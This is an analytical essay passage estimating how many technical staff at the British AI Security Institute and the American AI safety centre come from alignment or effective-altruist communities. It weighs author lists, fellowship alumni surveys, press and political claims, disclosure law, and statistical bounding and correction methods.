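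Unpublished work creates a larger gap. Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that "a lot of the activity is behind the scenes". The AI Security Institute says its Red Team shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. An institute would have good reason to withhold details of some tests of whether AI models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the people who run those tests come mostly from biology, intelligence and computer security, an author list will overstate the share of technical staff who come from the alignment and effective-altruist communities.

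Teams also publish at different rates. The AI Security Institute lists two Human Influence team posts and at least four Red Team posts from September 2025 to February 2026. Posts aren't papers, and some teams are bigger than others, but a team that publishes more gives more of its members a chance to appear in author lists.

The effect could be large. A hypothetical institute has 100 technical staff. Half of the 20 people in one team have a community background, as do one in ten of the other 80, so the true share is 18%. If everyone in that team publishes during the year but only 30 of the others do, and three of those 30 have a community background, the share among authors is 26% (13 out of 50). An analyst could correct for this by weighting each team's share by the team's size, but the institute doesn't publish team sizes, so the weights would have to be guesses.

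Outside co-authors can cause the opposite mistake, by adding people who never worked at the institute. The 2025 persuasion paper lists only other affiliations for half of its authors, and the 2026 paper does so for three of its eight. Those papers mark affiliations clearly, but many lists of an institute's work don't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which covers safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe), credits the institute with a seven-author paper on cyberattack risks. One of the seven leads a team at GovAI, which Jade Leung co-founded. Treating all seven as institute staff would add that person to the strict count because of a job they hold somewhere else.

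An author page on an alignment organisation's website can also be mistaken for proof of employment. The alignment group FAR.AI has a page for an institute researcher whose publications include work that FAR.AI helped to produce. Treating that page as evidence of a job would wrongly record a paid post there.

Short-term staff are another complication. UK AISI's *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence* offered a six-month placement. A resident might be named on a paper that came out after they left, and so appear in that year's author list but not on the staff. Publication can be slow even for an institute that works quickly, as when the Red Team posted findings from its alignment tests in November 2025, five months before the longer paper.

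### What the training programmes report

MATS, ARENA and GovAI all have graduates who later joined the British institute. ARENA runs a full-time course of about five weeks in machine-learning engineering for AI safety, and GovAI runs a three-month research fellowship. All three programmes are selective, so these graduates meet the broad definition.

The programmes' published figures mostly cover careers across the field. None of the following is a count of people at an institute.

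| Programme | Date | Who the figure covers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | Working or interning on alignment or control, or doing independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to answer | Type of employer | Inconsistent |
| MATS | Advertisement for summer 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025; no response rate | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% |
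| GovAI | Report on 2025 | Alumni a year after their fellowship; no response rate | A longer-term role in AI governance | About 60% |
| ARENA | June 2026 | All 26 people who finished the course | A confirmed full-time job in AI safety or alignment, starting within four months | 6 people (23%) |

The 2024 MATS survey has the most useful documentation. Richards reported that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 56 were known to be in one of those groups. The share of all alumni in those groups could therefore range from 36%, if no non-respondents were in them, to 90%, if all were.

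Only one of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, or making systems more powerful. In an erratum, MATS identified three such alumni, two of whom had first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. This suggests that people who answer promptly may differ from the rest. The categories also fit the institute's work badly. Someone testing models there for cyberattack skills might reasonably not have described the work as alignment or control, even though MATS had trained them.

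The 2025 survey should be more helpful because its questions covered types of employer, including government. But an unsigned analysis of the MATS data is inconsistent. Its text puts 50% to 80% or more of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while its table puts the share at 83% to 100%. For the latest cohort, the table has 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which would require nearly everyone to work at both. The analysis gives no figure for government, and even a correct one might miss institute employees who chose "AI safety" instead.

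MATS usually says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. One MATS advertisement gives this figure alongside a total of 446 fellows, as if it covered all of them, but another MATS notice applies it only to those who finished before 2025. Multiplying 446 by 80% would therefore be a mistake, and the result would still include people at companies, charities and universities as well as AI safety institutes.

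At least two MATS graduates have worked at the British institute. Joseph Bloom, its head of model transparency, recommends the programme in a testimonial on an archived MATS page, and a research scientist there lists it in a biography for MATS. Testimonials can identify individuals, but they can't show how common such careers are, because programmes choose them to attract applicants.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the institute among the employers of people who completed fellowships that year and of people leaving one-year research posts. Both statements would be true even if only one person had joined from each programme. The report also gives two different totals for that year's fellows, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training.

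GovAI's 60% figure could also leave out some of its alumni at the institute. It covers longer-term jobs in AI governance, and GovAI lists AI safety more broadly among the "other fields" that some of the remaining 40% enter. An alumnus who tests models in London could be in either group. But GovAI has now built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so it could probably count alumni by employer with little effort.

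In 2025, ARENA named the institute as one of its graduates' employers but didn't say how many worked there. Its latest survey covered everyone who finished the course, but it was taken on the last day, when most hadn't yet found a job. ARENA reported that all six confirmed offers had come before the course began. If the institute made one of those offers, the recipient would meet the broad definition, even though the institute had chosen them before they took the course. Eight of the 26 participants had come to the course from AI safety work or another fellowship.

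The Horizon Fellowship is more relevant to the American centre, since it places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its lists of fellows might show, for example, whether it sponsored the member of the centre's technical staff whose biography mentions a policy fellowship in the House of Representatives but no sponsor. A count of Horizon placements would need to separate fellows from permanent employees, because someone whose salary comes from outside the agency is closer to a secondee.

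### Why the programme figures don't add up to a total

Even if every programme published the number of its graduates at an institute, adding the numbers would count some people twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the careers of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine programmes, including MATS and GovAI, and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done another fellowship as well. Moving from one programme to the next is common enough that ARENA lists MATS places among its graduates' achievements.

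People also leave. According to a biography for MATS, one former GovAI researcher was a technical adviser at the British institute "until recently" and is now at Oxford. An alumni report written while they held that job might still list the institute as their destination. GovAI also seconds staff to DSIT, the institute's parent department, and someone counting carelessly could mistake them for recruits.

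Suppose three programmes report 12, 8 and 5 graduates at an institute, for a total of 25. If four people attended two of the programmes, there are 21 individuals. If five of them have since left, 16 remain. But if another 12 graduates work at the institute and never answered a survey, the correct number is 28. With these errors combined, the published total could be too high or too low, and readers couldn't tell which from the total alone.

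The total would also omit people who came from these communities without attending a programme. Someone who took a job at Redwood Research straight after a doctorate meets the strict definition but does not appear in any alumni report. Comparing alumni records with an author list would identify some of these people and help estimate how many are in neither source.

The simplest improvement would be for the programmes to compare their records. Each could search for alumni who now work at the institute, and one trusted person could remove the duplicates and publish only the total, to keep names private. The total would need a date, because a count from before the alignment team's departures in 2026 could be out of date a few months later.

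### Volunteer databases and online profiles

AI Watch, a website started by Issa Rice, tracks people and organisations in AI safety and records their affiliations. A database like this can supply names and job dates that are hard to find elsewhere, especially for people who worked at small non-profits before 2020. It is a poor basis for estimating the percentage of institute staff with a community background, because contributors add the people they come across, and someone who follows alignment research is much more likely to come across a former MIRI researcher than a former police analyst. If 15 of the 20 institute staff in such a database had a community background, the 75% would mostly reflect how people get into the database.

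Volunteers may also record that someone joined an institute but never notice that they left. A database is therefore best used to find people whose careers can be checked in other sources. A missing entry shouldn't count as evidence that someone has no community background.

Professional networking sites such as LinkedIn cover a wider range of people, including accountants and security specialists, but users decide what to list. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* relied on people who had listed their fellowships on LinkedIn, and found them much less likely to mention junior or less competitive programmes. That would hide some of the earliest contacts with the field, such as a short course that may have mattered a great deal to a student but seems too minor to mention a few years later.

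People who have done security work have stronger reasons to leave things out of their profiles. So might someone who expects a community link to attract criticism, although the link could equally be missing because space was short or the page is out of date. An analyst should record "no tie found" for these people and keep them separate from those whose full careers are known to have been outside these communities.

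Official biographies have the same weakness as networking profiles. The current MATS biography of the alignment author who once used the words "aspiring effective altruist" mentions a doctorate and research at the institute, but not effective altruism. The author may have dropped the label years ago, but the strict definition still applies. Without the old homepage, the cautious reader's strict count for the two papers would have been zero.

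## What press reports and critics have established

Since 2023, journalists, campaigners and politicians have argued that effective altruists have too much power over government AI policy. They have named individuals, added up grants and counted organisations, but none of the main investigations or political attacks counts how many institute staff came from effective altruism or alignment research. The investigations did uncover ties that official biographies omit, and the critics' argument about influence doesn't depend on a headcount.

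### The British taskforce in 2023

The most direct attempt to answer this question came in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy and disinformation, looked into members of the Frontier AI Taskforce and concluded that they included "several adherents" to effective altruism. It profiled Matt Clifford, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and David Krueger in its own report and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Of the four, only Krueger worked with the research team, while the others sat on the advisory board.

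Clifford drew complaints because DeepMind's founders had invested in his company, and Bengio because Google had given millions to Mila, his research institute. Neither complaint involved effective altruism, which leaves Christiano and Krueger as the "several adherents".

The evidence on Christiano is strong. He had publicly supported the movement on its websites and his own blogs, and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The case against Krueger rests mainly on five grants, listed by The Citizens, from funders linked to the movement and worth about $2.3 million in total. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" this sum, which is probably misleading, since research grants usually pay for students, staff and computing. He had also worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours, which is a closer tie than a grant. But it wasn't a salaried job, so he still falls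 just outside the strict definition.

The Citizens gave no total to compare these two with. A minister put the research team at 14 that autumn, and the advisory board had seven members. If Krueger was one of the 14, the two adherents made up about 10% of the combined 21. But The Citizens didn't report on 17 of the 21, so 10% is a minimum. The Taskforce's first progress report, which named three alignment organisations where its researchers had worked, is better evidence about the research team.

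Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and how the department's conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice. DSIT didn't respond. The article includes no reply from Christiano or Krueger.

Byline Times cited a Politico story about concerns over "Silicon Valley doomers" and their effect on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI agenda, but took no headcount from it. In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) wrote in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. He gave no number, so the claim could mean that they held a few influential posts or that they made up most of the staff. The claim was also about regulation, whereas the Taskforce tested models and did not regulate anyone.

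### Fellows in Washington

Bordelon wrote mainly about the United States. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of "more than a dozen" AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. His evidence came from documents, interviews and the biographies on Horizon's website.

None of those fellows could have been working at the US AI Safety Institute at the time, because the government established it a month after the article appeared. Bordelon also didn't say how many people worked on AI in the same offices, so his figure doesn't show what share of them were fellows.

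A salary from Open Philanthropy doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Bordelon that the programme didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagreed about them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" but promised not to expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, people worried about those risks were probably more likely to apply.

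In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into agencies' use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government. He wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies, and the copy of his Commerce letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites Bordelon's article. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he doubted that agencies could have carried out President Biden's AI order so quickly after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that they had borrowed the other staff they needed, though existing employees could also have done the work.

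Axios reported that Cruz asked the agencies for information about anyone they had taken on under the Act to help carry out the order. A full answer from Commerce would have covered any such staff at the US institute, including people on loan from universities who had no link to either community. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the letters but gives no figures from the agencies' replies.

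### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the US institute. It cited anonymous sources, described as "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat didn't say whether the sources worked at NIST, or how many people had made the threat.

VentureBeat's description would fit either two NIST employees or 200. Two would be less than 0.1% of NIST's staff of roughly 3,400, and 200 would be about 6%.

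According to the article, employees were angry partly because they feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and partly because, one source alleged, officials had rushed his hiring through without anyone knowing. Some of them might therefore have objected to any outsider appointed that way.

VentureBeat sought comment from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the institute's director Elizabeth Kelly, and Christiano, but published no reply from them. It quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work that Biden's order required, including on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists, saying that NIST was known for careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

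A week later, The Daily Beast repeated the story in stronger terms, describing "a mutiny brewing" at NIST and citing only VentureBeat. Ars Technica was more cautious when the Commerce Department confirmed the appointment in April. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, it called the VentureBeat report "controversial" and referred to staff opposition as "rumors".

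Ars Technica also looked for resignations. It found no public announcement from anyone at NIST who was considering leaving, and the Commerce Department doesn't comment on its staffing. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was "very pleased" to welcome the new leaders (NIST, 2024), but a director would say that in an official announcement anyway, so it doesn't show what the scientists thought.

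Some staff were probably unhappy about the appointment, but the evidence doesn't establish a revolt, and no resignation over it is publicly known. Even if every detail were true, the story would concern attitudes to one recruit. People who threatened to leave because of a colleague's ties to effective altruism were presumably not effective altruists, so the episode suggests, if anything, that such ties were unusual at NIST.

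### The Trump administration's charges

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known charges of 2025. In October he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge concerned Anthropic's lobbying, not the staff of the government's testing centre.

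In November, Sacks said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. Weiss-Blatt had added up donations from a few wealthy people and mapped hundreds of groups, including university laboratories and blogs, but she had not counted officials. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also valued AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were more fragmented than Sacks suggested.

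In March 2026, Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, repeated the claim without saying how many staffers had done so.

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of the AI industry, later counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who had joined the industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of them and Anthropic 14, so fewer than 14% had gone to Anthropic. Sacks may have meant only the small group who wrote AI policy, among whom the share could be much higher. Still, a job taken after leaving government, like Kelly's at Anthropic, doesn't show that someone came from the alignment or effective-altruist communities.

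In September 2026 the administration attacked effective altruism itself. The Pentagon used the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military (Nolan and Forlini). Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that Sacks again attacked organisations linked to the movement for promoting tougher regulation. These attacks targeted AI companies, donors and campaigners. Three months earlier, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had praised the "informed experts" at the government's own testing centre.

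The removal of Collin Burns was the staffing decision most closely related to these disputes. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes it to his ties to Anthropic.

Effective altruists have mostly answered by defending the movement's record. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, pointed to $1.4 billion directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. By November the movement was also facing accusations of cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). This charitable record is a good answer to the claim that the movement is sinister, but it has little bearing on who should test AI models.

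### Why the same names recur

The table shows what each of the main sources counted, and whom it linked to effective altruism at the two institutes.

| Source | What it counted | Number | Total for comparison | Institute people linked to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Citizens | Taskforce members called adherents | 2 | None | Christiano, Krueger |
| Bordelon | Fellows paid by Open Philanthropy | More than 12 | None | None |
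| VentureBeat | NIST staff threatening to resign | Not stated | None | Christiano |
| Roytburg, on Sacks's charge | Donations and groups | Over $1 billion, hundreds of groups | None | None |
| Revolving Door Project | Biden officials who joined the AI industry | More than 100 | None | None |

Only two people appear in the last column, and Christiano is listed twice because he advised the British taskforce before joining the American institute. Someone who read all the coverage could easily think there were many more people.

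Journalists look for people who are powerful, famous or controversial. A former effective altruist who tests AI for the government can be a story, while a former bank engineer doing the same job almost never is. The effect on the share of people with such ties in news coverage is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of people with ties divided by the number without:

**odds in the coverage = odds among staff × how many times likelier someone with ties is to be reported on**

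Suppose that ten of an institute's 100 staff have ties to the movement, and that journalists are ten times as likely to write about each of them as about any other staff member. About 53% of the staff in the coverage would then have ties. With only five such staff, the figure would be about 34%.

The Citizens linked two of the four people it profiled to effective altruism. If it was ten times as likely to profile someone with such links as someone without them, that result would be consistent with a true share of only 9%. Nobody knows how strong any such preference was, so the profiles can't be used to estimate the true share.

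News coverage can also miss people who have ties. A junior researcher who once worked at Redwood Research is unlikely to be profiled, so press reports may exaggerate the share of staff with ties while naming only a fraction of them.

Some journalists also rely on weak signs of membership. The Daily Beast wrote that there are "many ways to tell" when someone subscribes to effective altruism. Its example was a man who co-wrote a report for the State Department and denied being an effective altruist. The article cited his long presence on the forum LessWrong and some past work with MIRI, though it was unclear what that work involved. Forum posts don't count under either definition, and the work might not either.

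### What ties prove

The critics' best argument is that a few senior officials can have more influence than their numbers suggest, especially if the same donor also pays for the outside experts they consult. A small group can then seem to have broad independent support. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wants more attention to present harms such as bias, told Bordelon that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than their opponents. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, also argues that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that gives priority to the far future, receive "outsized resources".

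The Washington Examiner documented a case of this kind in the Biden White House. Jason Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. After joining the White House in 2021, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to recruit Benjamin Buchanan from the center. Buchanan then helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The two men helped shape a major policy, although they would be a tiny fraction of any count of White House staff.

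Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so a donor wasn't paying for a public official.

Defenders also argue that governments must recruit from a small field, where many qualified candidates will know each other and have had the same funders. Bordelon found that the network's supporters and critics agreed that it grew partly because Washington was short of staff with technical knowledge. Zwetsloot said he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

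This is a good explanation of why the ties exist, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. A government could need these specialists and still end up with too narrow a range of views.

The other reply is that ties don't show bias. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's links didn't mean donors dictated their opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Levine similarly said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophic risks.

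I find this reply convincing against the charge that officials were following a donor's orders, but less convincing against Raji's complaint. If donors pick people who already agree with them, they don't need to give orders, and the people they help into government could still push policy in one direction.

Critics often combine this complaint with a charge of financial self-interest. Raji told Bordelon that licences for advanced AI would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had links to Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Levine answered that such rules would impose costs on the largest developers and spare smaller ones. Even if a rule would benefit Anthropic, that doesn't show why an official supports it, because the official can also sincerely fear a catastrophe.

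To show bias, critics would need evidence about decisions, such as an institute dropping a well-supported project on present harms, or its staff reading a test result as more alarming than equally qualified outsiders did. The press investigations contain no such evidence. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that there should be "full disclosure" of where the fellows came from, a step that doesn't require proof of bias.

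If a few senior posts matter more than a headcount, elected politicians also have much influence over the institutes, because they can replace the people in charge. The American centre lost two directors in four months in 2026. ABC News reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that some critics feared it might soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

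## Confidentiality and the size of the unseen remainder

The British government doesn't publish the names of most AI Security Institute staff, so outsiders can't look them up. *Director AISI*, an advertisement the institute published in June 2026, describes an organisation of approximately 200 people, more than 100 of them technical. The New York Times's figure of roughly 100 employees therefore almost certainly covered only the technical staff. The newspaper wrote that the staff came from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. Of these groups, people from intelligence agencies leave the fewest public traces.

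### Who gets named in Britain

British departments publish charts of their staff twice a year. The Cabinet Office's *Organogram of Staff Roles & Salaries* covers every role, but gives names and salaries only for senior civil servants. According to a minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament, departments name people from permanent secretary down to the second-lowest senior grade, roughly director level. They leave out the names of deputy directors, under a policy that dates from 2010. An ordinary researcher at the institute ranks below deputy director and would appear only as a post, without a name.

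Sometimes the charts omit the job title as well as the name. In the Cabinet Office chart for September 2025, one entry in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, has neither. If the institute had posts like that, an outsider couldn't tell whether to count them as technical.

Freedom of information requests don't reveal much more. When DSIT withheld the names of the institute's recruits in 2024, it relied on section 40(2) of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts other people's personal data if releasing it would break data-protection principles. This exemption is absolute, so DSIT didn't have to apply the public interest test that many other exemptions require. DSIT also replaced specific job titles with generic ones, such as "Technical Staff (AI Safety Institute)", so that nobody could work out who held the posts.

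Britain's information regulator, the ICO, tells authorities in *Requests for personal data about public authority employees* (2020) to weigh the legitimate interest in a name against the employee's rights. Senior staff and people who represent their organisation to outsiders should expect more disclosure. Authorities may also have to release junior officials' names, because the ICO sets no grade below which names always stay secret. However, someone has to justify releasing personal data, whereas under the public interest test an authority has to justify withholding information. An authority has a stronger case for refusal if an earlier release led people to target individuals.

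Past employers are probably protected in the same way as names, since the ICO's *Part one* lists a person's qualifications and training as examples of personal data. But a total identifies nobody unless the group is very small, so someone could ask how many of the institute's technical staff had listed any of 15 named alignment or effective-altruist organisations as a past employer when they applied. The department wouldn't have to decide who counted as an effective altruist. At ten minutes per application, checking 100 people would take about 17 hours, under the 24-hour limit beyond which a central department can refuse a request on cost under the 2004 fees regulations. The department might reply that it no longer had the applications, but this is the easiest way to count paid posts, the better of the two markers in the strict definition.

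Security clearance explains less of the secrecy than one might expect. The advertisement for a director requires a "security check", the level of vetting for people who regularly handle secret material. But the de Zoete and Burnikell letter to the Prime Minister names both directors, so a post that requires clearance isn't necessarily secret. Staff on loan from GCHQ are harder to identify, because Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that relates to the intelligence agencies, again without a public interest test, and those agencies rarely name anyone below their most senior officials.

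### When a career becomes a belief

British law gives extra protection to data that reveal someone's political opinions or "religious or philosophical beliefs", according to the ICO's *What is special category data?* Effective altruism may well count as a philosophical belief. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify under discrimination law if it was sincere and serious and concerned an important part of human life. Data-protection law is separate, but by that standard an effective altruist who gave away a tenth of their income would have a good argument that their belief qualifies.

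The protection also covers guesses. In an example from the ICO's *Special category data*, a political party uses software to infer constituents' religion from their names so that it can send them festival cards. However confident the party is in the result, it is handling data about religious belief and shouldn't do so without explicit consent. In October 2024 the ICO stopped treating the certainty of an inference as relevant, though it said it was explaining the same policy more clearly.

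The column headings in a count of staff therefore matter. An entry that reads "Redwood Research, 2021 to 2023" is ordinary personal data, but a column headed "effective altruist" that is filled in from that job records a guess about belief. The self-description marker is easier to justify legally, because one of the permitted grounds covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It is less certain that this ground still covers a sentence on a homepage its author abandoned years ago.

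The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* states that nobody may use such data without a permitted ground or explicit consent, however good their reason. The only potential exemption is for journalism, academia, art or literature in the public interest. A newspaper or university might therefore be able to compile a list that the institute's personnel department could not lawfully compile.

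### American rules

The United States is more open about names. An Office of Personnel Management regulation makes most federal employees' names, job titles, grades, salaries and workplaces available to the public. An agency can refuse a request for a list selected in a way that would reveal more than those details. A request for the names of everyone at the American centre should therefore have a better chance of succeeding than a request for only those who once worked at an alignment organisation. The regulation covers federal employees, so the list could still omit guest researchers and other associates.

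The American Freedom of Information Act covers records of staff members' earlier careers, but it lets agencies withhold personnel files if their release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". In *Core v. United States Postal Service* (1984), a federal appeals court ordered the release of successful applicants' education and work history, but not that of unsuccessful ones. Someone asking for the redacted CVs of the centre's staff could cite that case. The Commerce Department could reply that a past job at an alignment non-profit has become much more sensitive since the administration began attacking effective altruism.

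The centre would find it harder to justify legally compiling its own list of effective altruists. With a few exceptions, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech and association. A list of people who had publicly supported the movement looks very much like such a record.

### Limits that need no guesses

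Missing careers don't make a calculation impossible. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, and an outsider traces 30 careers and finds that 12 of those people have a community background. If none of the other 70 has one, the share is 12%. If all 70 do, it is 82%. The true share must lie between the two:

**lowest share = traced people with the background ÷ all staff**

**highest share = (traced people with the background + untraced people) ÷ all staff**

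The gap between the lower and upper limits is 70 points because nobody has traced the careers of 70 percent of the staff. Classifying the 30 traced staff more accurately would move both limits but not change the gap. Narrowing the gap to ten points would require tracing 90 careers in total.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should start with limits like these and then show how much each added assumption narrows them. The table does this for the same example.

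| Assumption about the other 70 people | Possible share of all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 82% |
| At least 20 came from intelligence or the police and have no community background | 12% to 62% |
| They are no likelier to have the background than the traced 30 | 12% to 40% |
| They are between a quarter and half as likely to have it | 19% to 26% |
| They are exactly as likely to have it | 40% |

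Anyone who reports 40% without comment is making the assumption in the last row, which is usually a poor one. Untraced staff are probably less likely to have the background, since alignment researchers are easier to trace than most of their colleagues. But the share could be higher among untraced staff if enough people with ties don't disclose them. The range from 19% to 26% looks the most precise only because it rests on the strongest assumption.

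### Correcting for classification errors

These limits also assume that whoever traced the 30 careers classified them correctly. The accuracy of a classification method depends on its *sensitivity*, the fraction of people with the background whom it identifies, and its *specificity*, the fraction of people without the background whom it leaves out.

The people whom the method identifies are a mixture of correct cases and mistakes:

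**observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Rearranging this gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a reader of short biographies classifies 30% of an institute's staff as having a community background. Suppose also that the method has a sensitivity of 0.6, so it misses 40% of the people who have that background, and a specificity of 0.95, so it wrongly includes 5% of those who don't. The corrected share is (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or about 45%. In a staff of 100, about 45 people would have the background. The reader would find 27 of them and wrongly add three others, for a total of 30.

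The corrected share depends heavily on the two error rates. It falls to 33% if the sensitivity is 0.8 instead of 0.6, or if the sensitivity stays at 0.6 but the specificity is 0.85. False positives especially affect low shares. If the reader had found only 5%, every one of those cases could be a mistake at a specificity of 0.95.

Nobody has measured these rates for institute staff. Official biographies probably miss many paid posts. Jade Leung's, for example, omits her job at GovAI. A researcher could measure the rates by collecting full CVs from 40 or 50 staff volunteers, having a second person classify the same people from public records alone, and comparing the results. If volunteers have fuller public profiles than their colleagues, as they might, the test would overstate the method's accuracy.

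### Two overlapping lists

A different method estimates how many people with the background are missing from every list. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one researcher finds 20 staff with a community background through papers, and another finds 15 through training programmes' alumni records. Ten names are on both lists. The alumni records have therefore caught ten of the 20 people on the first list, or half. If they caught half of everyone else too, their 15 names are half of the total, which must be 30:

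**estimated total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both**

The two lists together contain 25 different people, so about five are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance could move the estimated total by about seven in either direction, though it can't be lower than the 25 people already found.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect someone's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here, because active alignment researchers are more likely both to publish and to have attended a programme. Suppose the true total is 40 people, of whom 20 are publicly active and 20 are not. The papers include 16 of the active people and four of the others, and the alumni records include 12 of the active people and three of the others. We would then expect about ten people to be on both lists, nearly all of them from the active group. The list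 lengths and overlap would be the same as before, so the formula would again give 30, which is ten too few.

Confidential posts lower the estimate further, because someone who never publishes and never attended a programme can't appear on either list. Matching errors raise it by making the overlap look smaller, as when one list has a person's maiden name and the other has their married name.

The public alumni figures can't provide a second list for the British institute. MATS reports more than 200 alumni at eight named employers, including the institute, and at others it doesn't name, but it doesn't break down the total by employer. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, also lists the institute among its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many work there.

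### The range for the British institute

Public records of the kinds described earlier show the careers of ten current technical staff. Seven, including Chris Summerfield and Xander Davies, co-wrote the institute's two papers from spring 2026. The others are Pawan Mudigonda and two MATS graduates (Joseph Bloom and a research scientist). A name alone doesn't show a person's background. For example, MATS lists six members of the Red Team as mentors but gives no biography for two of them.

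One of the ten clearly meets the strict definition, and a generous reader would count two. Four clearly meet the broad definition, and a generous reader would count eight. The calculations below assume that the institute has exactly 100 technical staff, that all ten still work there, and that those who also work at Oxford count as staff. They count Bloom and the research scientist only under the broad definition, because the public evidence for both is of training rather than a job at an alignment organisation. Each range runs from the lowest result under the cautious reading to the highest under the generous one.

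| Assumption about the other 90 people | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% to 92% | 4% to 98% |
| They are no likelier to have the background than the traced ten | 1% to 20% | 4% to 80% |
| They are between a quarter and half as likely to have it | 3% to 11% | 13% to 44% |

Without assumptions, then, public records say almost nothing about the share.

The assumption in the last row is a judgement. The share of people from the alignment and effective-altruist communities should be well below that of the traced ten, because six of those ten careers were found through MATS's website, where people with alignment backgrounds are bound to be overrepresented, and because the untraced staff include most of those who work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and ordinary software. The share is unlikely to be close to zero, because the institute also has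 alignment and control teams and recruits from at least two alignment training programmes.

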